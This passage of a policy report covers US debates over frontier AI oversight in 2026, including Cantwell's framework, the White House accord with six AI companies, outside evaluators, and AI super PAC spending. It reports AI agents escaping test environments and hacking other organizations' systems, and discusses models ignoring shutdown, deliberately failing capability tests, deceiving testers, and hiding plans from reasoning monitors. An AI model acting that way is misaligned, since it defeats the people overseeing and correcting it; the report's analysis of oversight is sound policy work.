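Liability also encourages caution beforehand, but a court can award damages only after harm has occurred, and no company could compensate the public for a severe loss of control. To act before harm occurs, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, by evaluators embedded in the companies. He also wanted developers to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Investigators could use it to trace what an agent did and why, though a model may not always write down its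 actual reasons.

These proposals address the gap that MIRI identified in S. 2938, because evaluators would see a model before the company started using it internally. They would also have been more relevant to the July breach than a test just before public release.

Hawley invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stayed closer to Trump's position, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting.

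### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell released her own six-point framework on 7 October, after the Senate had left. She wanted NIST, CAISI's parent body, to set frontier-model standards that addressed catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Systems that could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would receive closer review.

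Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers were meeting the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system develops itself or other models without human instruction.

This was a considerable change from Cantwell's earlier positions. Her September statement on testing mentioned only cyberattacks and weapons. Earlier in 2026 she had cosponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would establish NIST's AI centre in law and have it write voluntary testing standards. She now wanted much stronger federal oversight and named the kind of behaviour that had alarmed Congress over the summer.

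A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by subject, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said government specialists would be better placed to judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, while outside testers might have more expertise in agents that deceive their operators or escape. This division makes sense because private evaluators such as Apollo Research have done much of the work on deception, but CAISI would still need enough experts of its own to check the outside tests.

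The framework had no legislative text, and Cantwell left enforcement for later. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. The missing details make the framework hard to compare with the Thune–Klobuchar draft, which was less specific about loss of control but included a power to block releases. Under Cantwell's framework, NIST could write a good standard on deception but have no way to stop a model that failed it.

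### The case against a new law

House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated, and told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so without waiting for government. He rejected any moratorium on development because he thought it would lose the United States its lead over China.

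The argument about China is strongest against a long pause that applies only to American companies. It is weaker against the Senate draft, which would have covered few models and let most development continue. The harm to American developers would have depended on how quickly officials reviewed those models. If a review took six months and a Chinese company released an equally capable system in the meantime, American developers could lose customers without making anyone safer. Thune believed Congress could regulate the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the race.

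Self-regulation is faster, since companies know their own systems and can change a safety procedure in a day, while a federal agency might need a year. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that does not. This may be why some of the industry's leaders were calling for a collective slowdown, and it is a weakness in Johnson's suggestion that each company could decide for itself.

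President Trump went further than Johnson, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" in a post on 14 September and comparing it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He also wrote that China's President Xi had promised not to stand in the way of AI, and that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. In another post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

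The administration's two interventions in June give some support to the claim about existing powers. But export controls are poorly suited to an agent that escapes during a test on American servers, and OpenAI's cooperation was at least formally voluntary.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Such calls may be more believable because they go against the leaders' financial interest. But large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That motive fits the executives better than it fits Coxon, who had given up a job at one of those companies.

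Some Republicans, including Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, took a middle position. Tillis did not think the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to design its own rules first, in something like a Manhattan Project. Congress could then write some of those rules into law, with consequences for companies that broke them. This approach might produce workable standards fairly quickly, but it would give the companies most of the influence over their content.

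At the hearing on 30 September, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Ernst acknowledged fears about the technology but said the United States had to keep innovating.

### Why nothing passed before the recess

When Reuters described the draft on 11 September, the House had one scheduled week of work left before the 3 November election, and the Senate had three. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Once the House left, even a bill that passed the Senate unanimously could not have become law before the election.

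Disagreements over testing, preemption and the government's power to block models explain the negotiators' failure to introduce a bill better than the short calendar does. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. By late September, he and Klobuchar both said the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), adding that he was frustrated.

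Party leaders could not easily resolve these disagreements because their own members were divided. Democrats generally favoured stricter rules than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" within both parties. Hawley wanted new liability rules, while many other Republicans wanted Congress to hold back. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation became news. John Barrasso of Wyoming, their second-ranking leader, saw no proposal close to a vote and pointed to other priorities.

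Trump's opposition made a compromise less attractive. Supporters were already struggling to find 60 senators, and overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of both chambers. A Republican senator who supported the draft risked a dispute with the president just before an election, over a bill that was unlikely to become law. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September gave reluctant members another reason to wait. Johnson attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

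Solender noted that crises have recently produced some of the few large bipartisan laws, such as the infrastructure and semiconductor acts that followed the pandemic. The September warnings got members working together, including two House members from different parties who were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would begin work on a federal framework. But the House was due to leave less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation, which was hardly enough time to agree on a new form of regulation.

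Cruz said any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. Kennedy, whose own bill had failed, doubted that a broader AI bill could pass even then.

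## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, as the Senate talks stalled, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI while Sam Altman spoke at the company's developer conference. Microsoft, which takes part in the secret review framework under June's Executive Order 14409, did not sign.

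Trump posted the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on Truth Social. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it has one page of commitments and one of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's popular name just means AI.

### The four layers

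The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each signatory to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
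2. An internal team. The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that any problems get fixed.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

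Large banks and listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, so the signatories' directors will find most of this familiar.

The second and fourth layers address a problem that was in the news that day. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team could have taken those warnings to directors who had no launch date to meet. That would be an improvement, but it depends on what "empower" means. The accord doesn't specify whether companies must let the team stop a test, which would make it much more useful than a team that can only write a memo about it.

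The board committee's independence will also vary. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. Directors there may still ask hard questions, but they can't easily overrule him.

### Loss of control and scheming in the accord

The accord specifically names only one model behaviour, which is hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino traces this wording to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization.

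This clause clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, or one that copies its weights to a server it has no permission to use. It therefore covers the most likely route to a severe loss of control. But it probably doesn't cover an agent that ignores a shutdown command without touching any other system, or a model that deliberately fails a test of its abilities.

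For those cases, the companies have promised only to monitor "alignment". Alignment normally includes not deceiving the developers, so a company that took the word seriously would look for scheming. However, the phrase "around areas like" might limit the monitoring to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A company could then check that its model refuses to help with pathogens without testing whether it hides its abilities. The word "like" permits work on deception but doesn't require it. The same is true of "such as" in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 mandate for CAISI.

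The verbs also differ, since a company must *ensure* that its models do not hack but only *monitor* their alignment. Ensuring is a promise about results, so on a literal reading, another incident like July's would break the accord even if the company had taken every known precaution. The companies probably did not mean to promise that much.

In some ways the accord is broader than the federal measures before it. The June order selects models by their hacking ability, while the accord also covers how they tend to behave. Its first layer applies during training, so a company would have to monitor a model long before release, as MIRI had wanted S. 2938 to require. It also lacks the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for tests, which might have excused the Hugging Face breach. However, the signatories did not promise to report incidents to the government, so a company that caught a model lying to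 its testers would have to tell its own board but perhaps no one else.

### The order renaming AI

The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order is legally separate from the accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and deals with vocabulary. Agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* lists websites, reports and policy papers among these documents.

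Existing laws stay as they are, because a president cannot amend a statute by order. One definition that remains in force, given in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This covers very simple recommendation programs as well as frontier models. It also covers a system that has started to pursue another aim, if it can still work towards the objectives people gave it.

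The definition could change later. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The proposal was therefore due on 28 November. Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress only replaced the name, little would change for developers. A definition limited to very capable systems would matter more, since rules written for AI in general might stop applying to ordinary software.

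Until then, the main effect is likely to be confusion. S. 2938 and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban both use "superintelligence" for something much narrower than AI in general, while an agency that reports on its use of "Super Intelligence" may be describing ordinary software, such as a mail-sorting program. Anyone searching federal documents for plans to deal with systems beyond human ability will now have to check which meaning each one uses.

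### The SI Force

The accord did not name anyone to follow up on it. Within days of the meeting, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

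Clayton has relevant experience, though his job title makes him seem an odd choice. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, he oversaw the rules on how public companies audit their accounts, and the accord resembles those rules. The intelligence agencies also know a good deal about hacking, and one of them, the NSA, already decides which models the June order covers. But the Director of National Intelligence coordinates spy agencies and has no power to license or fine an AI company. An intelligence official may also be reluctant to publish much about what the companies have done.

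On 3 December the task force met executives from the six companies to set deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The article lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December. Standards for the controls and the first board reviews are to follow in January 2027.

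The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing but only four weeks after the meeting. That leaves companies very little time to choose an auditor, agree on access and confidentiality, and sign a contract, so those that already work with outside evaluators have a considerable advantage. Others may pick whichever firm is available.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. An auditor who started work on 20 December to check whether a company monitors its agents properly would not know whether that means reviewing every action an agent takes or only a sample, because the companies will not have settled the question until January. The companies may have wanted the auditors' advice on the standards, which would be sensible, but an auditor who helped write a standard may find it harder to admit later that it is too weak.

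### If a company misses a deadline

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism with the accord, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and companies that miss the December deadlines appear to face no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding.

Asked about misuse of the models, Trump told reporters "we are going to nab them" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies pursue criminals and spies, but hiring an auditor late isn't a crime. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which probably has the best legal argument because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission would be little threat to a company that missed the deadline by two weeks, but it might be a greater one to a company that advertised independent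 audits and never arranged any.

Investors could also apply some pressure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, so a false statement about its audits could be expensive. OpenAI already faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The accord might help plaintiffs in similar cases in future, since they could argue that a company had fallen short of precautions its own leaders called critical.

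The White House also has informal power. In June, OpenAI limited a launch at its request. The White House could pressure a company that ignored the accord, though restricting a model because its developer had not yet formed a committee would be extraordinary. Bad publicity is a more likely consequence, but outsiders would have to know about the failure, and the accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' names, the audits, or the dates they completed each step.

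### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have made more specific promises about outside assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is best known for its work on scheming, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand what models are doing and why.

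| | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic grants employee-like access | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Anthropic, within narrow limits |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it | Each assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI, for confidential information |

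On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than OpenAI's assessors have at OpenAI. Someone with roughly an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead, such as an alarmed message from an engineer, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's arrangement is not typical even there. OpenAI has the advantage of more varied assessors, so if Apollo overlooks a sign of deception in a model's behaviour, Goodfire might find it in the model's internals.

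The power to redact matters less than it may seem if a company uses it honestly. If METR found that a model had switched off its monitoring, Anthropic could reasonably remove details of how the monitoring works, since other models or attackers might exploit them, and leave the finding in. A delay could do more damage. If an assessor agreed to OpenAI's request to hold a critical report for two months, the public might already be using the model when the report came out.

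Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is flattering to both organizations, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

Both companies could probably offer these assessors as their third layer, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but auditors and evaluators do different jobs. If a company uses software to flag anything suspicious in its agents' written reasoning, an auditor might check 500 transcripts, confirm that the software read all of them and that staff followed up every flag, and conclude that the control works as intended. The audit would find nothing wrong even if a model had learned to keep its real plans out of its written reasoning. An evaluator such as Apollo would try to provoke the model into deceiving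 somebody and see whether the software caught it. The evaluator's test is far more informative about scheming, but a company could satisfy the accord without it.

Both announcements came after the signing, but they go well beyond the accord's text, so it is hard to know how much the accord contributed to them. Its effect will be easier to judge at companies that had no such arrangement when they signed.

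### Speed, expertise and later law

The best thing about the accord is that it was reached at all. The Senate failed to agree on a bill in September, and even a bill that passed would have needed months of rule-writing before companies had to do anything. The accord took effect without a vote, and if the companies keep to the dates, all four layers will be at least partly in place by the end of January. That speed matters a lot if dangerous systems could arrive in 2027.

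In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the document as a path to a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

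Supporters of self-regulation also have a point about expertise. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. CAISI, with its small budget and departing staff, would struggle to inspect six companies at once. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can examine these models usefully. Outside inspectors would need access and skilled staff, and a law could provide for both.

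The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on weak standards, or on standards that favor large developers and burden small ones. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, and the accord cannot exempt them from it.

The signatories accept that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Senator Thom Tillis favoured this sequence of industry rules first and a law later. The Biden administration followed a roughly similar one. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House, including outside testing of their models, and Biden's order three months later required developers to share their test results. By January 2027 Congress might have working examples of all four layers to copy, and some idea of what they cost.

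It is unclear whether the accord makes a law more likely. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", but David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as done. If the accord works reasonably well, members of Congress who don't want to act will have a better excuse. A bad failure may itself be the incident that a law was supposed to prevent.

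### No enforcer, and auditors on the payroll

Critics object most to the lack of any penalty. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. "Only" is too strong, since a company's own staff can prevent many accidents, but his argument about the race is serious. If a board committee holds back a model because it deceives its monitors, the accord gives the committee no assurance that competitors will also wait. Several industry leaders had called for slower development before the White House meeting, but the accord they signed does not commit anyone to slowing down.

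Another weakness of the external audits is that the company chooses its auditor and normally pays for the audit, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. American financial auditing had the same problem. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord includes a committee of independent directors but does not put them in charge of choosing the auditor, and it has no equivalent public board to inspect the auditors.

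Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and called the accord's gap on this point a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the criticism is fair. Under the accord, a company could hire a small consultancy with no experience of frontier models, give it a week and a narrow brief, and report on 31 December that it had an independent auditor. A government-approved list of auditors, or a minimum level of access for them, would prevent this, and some of the bills pending in Congress would give such verification bodies a legal basis.

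## Super PAC and industry spending in the 2026 elections

While AI executives were making safety promises to the White House, some of them were also paying to influence the congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Most of the $79 million came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First.

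### Two networks and their backers

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Citation Needed's online spending tracker page, *Leading the Future*, lists the network's largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, at $12.5 million each. The network passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements promoting federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

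Published totals for Leading the Future's fundraising range from about $75 million to $125 million. Koltai (2026) gives the higher figure in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The committee's reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) support the lower one. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and reported another $25 million in contributions for the first three months of 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026). Koltai also found that it had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election. That would leave around $23 million of the $75 million, close to the "just over $20M" that Stan says it had left. The higher total may include pledges, or gifts to parts of the network that do not report to the FEC.

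Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic representative, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Much of the PACs' money comes from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Its organizers claimed to have raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

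Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company has given it millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition may have little practical effect, because a group that uses one donor's money for lobbying and issue advertisements can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The rival networks both support some guardrails and differ most over whether a federal standard should preempt state laws, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Anthropic's February 2026 description of Public First Action as opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Based on that wording, the group might accept preemption in return for a strong enough federal law.

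| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Spent on congressional races by early December 2026 | $37.6 million | $26.4 million through its two party arms |
| Largest single campaign | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| State AI laws | Override them with one national framework | Keep them unless Congress adopts adequate safeguards |

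According to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, Meta has more than $65 million in at least four committees of its own, including one devoted to California. They work mainly in state politics, where legislators write the laws that Congress might preempt.

Spending by Innovation Council, a group allied with Trump, is harder to track. As a nonprofit, it does not have to disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files an annual report with the tax authorities, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* However, it must report any federal campaign advertisements it buys.

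### Advertisements about other subjects

Super PACs influence elections mostly through independent expenditures, which pay for television ads, leaflets and other material supporting or opposing a candidate, without the campaign's involvement. The candidate does not have to agree with the donors.

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms similarly ran advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. An earlier advertisement for Gober came closest to mentioning AI in a line about investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

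It makes sense for the donors to leave AI out of their advertisements. An advertisement only has to help a candidate win, and the candidate will know who paid for it even if voters don't. Polls that Koltai cites show distrust of AI among supporters of both parties, so mentioning it might lose votes.

Voters would have trouble telling from the committees' names, which ArcaMax called "nondescript", that an AI company was involved. The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, which were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)). If the allegation is right, the public cannot tell which firms made the advertisements.

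### How one defeat can warn others

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a very large reserve and used it to attack candidates who favoured strict regulation and promote industry-friendly candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), enough for almost four more campaigns as large as the one it had just run against Alex Bores. A House member considering whether to sponsor a strict AI bill in July might have found it easier to work on another subject, even if they thought an attack unlikely. Bores had warned before the vote that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress, Newsday reported.

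The threat works only if politicians believe it, and Fairshake's record in 2026 may have made it less credible. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate, but he won. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a devastating defeat for the crypto committees and argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear them.

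### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In 2026 he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the party's primary on 23 June was almost certain to win in November.

Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, nearly all of what Leading the Future's network spent against candidates in 2026. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, about 81% of its spending on all races, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*.

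Most of the supporting money came late. Jobs and Democracy had spent $2.98 million on the race by 29 May, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending. The group therefore spent about four-fifths of its total in the last 25 days. About two weeks before the vote, four Anthropic employees gave Public First's committees a combined $2.15 million.

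Bores lost even though his side had almost twice as much AI money. Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)).

The candidate Leading the Future attacked lost, but the group did not get an opponent of regulation in Congress, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described the result as neither a simple case of AI money working nor a sign that future candidates would avoid the subject. Public First's donors gained less from their spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that they had wanted to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

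It is hard to know how many votes either campaign changed. Bores would have tied Lasher if about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him, so the attacks could have decided the race. Many other factors could have too, since voters had issues besides AI to consider and the field included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a lawyer turned activist.

### South Carolina, Colorado and the safer bets

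Among candidates in competitive November races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of the amount range from about $4.1 million just after the election to $5.2 million in later filings. The later figure includes $2.51 million from Building the Future, a committee for candidates who support data centres. The committee began running advertisements in mid-October and spent money only on Graham (Transformer's *Building the Future*).

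Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The support may have hurt Graham by drawing attention to an unpopular cause, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and Iowa, so Graham might have lost even without AI money on either side.

The same caution applies to Public First's best result. Jobs and Democracy spent $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel took the seat. Another committee that favours AI regulation, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary. Public First's failures in November included Alabama, where Rhett Marques lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, after the group had spent about $960,000 to help Marques win the Republican primary.

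Results in the primaries were also mixed. AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March (Fortune, 2026). In the Texas runoffs in May, all four candidates backed by AI money won, three with support from Public First and one with support from American Mission.

Some of the victories are weak evidence of the money's influence because the candidates were already well ahead. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober, who won the Texas nomination without a runoff. Transformer took this as a sign that the race had never been close. American Mission also spent about $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who won the primary by five points. She lost in November, after the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

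Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on a likely winner can buy goodwill with someone who will soon vote on legislation, and it improves the group's record of victories.

### What the lobbyists wanted

Companies also lobby whoever is elected. The Reform Compass counted 307 lobbyists working for a group of technology companies including OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for, so leaked drafts and public letters are often better evidence of what they want.

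OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills, much as Leading the Future later did. More surprisingly, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already under discussion, and argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim cited Bores among the draft's critics.

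A modest bill may be more likely to pass, and someone who expects dangerous systems soon might prefer a weak law to none. Hashim counters that a weak law could use up Congress's interest and prevent a stronger one. The draft shows that a company can fund a campaign for stronger safeguards while asking Congress for less than many safety advocates want. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that suit its business.

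### The November results and public opinion

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so they will lead both the House and the Senate from January 2027. White lists six Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans. If Democrats lost none of their own, those gains would turn the 53–47 Republican majority of 2025 into a 53–47 Democratic one. They would still be well short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

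The outcome was poor for Leading the Future, which spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White found that crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, so the combined figures make the AI groups look less successful than they were.

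Voters' hostility to AI may also reveal little about their views on loss of control. The Gallup poll quoted in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Someone who worries about noise or water use may have no opinion on whether the government should test models for deception. The distrust that Koltai describes in both parties is broader, but it does not amount to support for a particular bill. In July, Axios saw no sign that candidates were winning or losing on AI alone.

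### Did money stall the bills?

The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for".

Congress's record in 2026 partly fits that view. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would have required developers to report incidents and hire outside auditors. Party leaders control the floor schedule, so a leader who wanted to please donors could leave such a bill unscheduled.

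Explanations other than industry spending fit at least as well. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described lawmakers swamped with other work while the Senate was away until 14 September. The Senate negotiators could not agree on terms, President Trump opposed new rules, and a single objection blocked each request for unanimous consent. Some of the resistance also predates the spending. Ted Cruz, whose committee received S. 2938, was trying to suspend state AI laws before Leading the Future existed.

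Leading the Future's main goal was a federal override of state AI laws. The group raised $50.3 million in 2025, but Congress left an override out of the defence bill that December. This is some evidence against the claim that donors get what they pay for. However, blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, so the group may still have influenced the safety bills.

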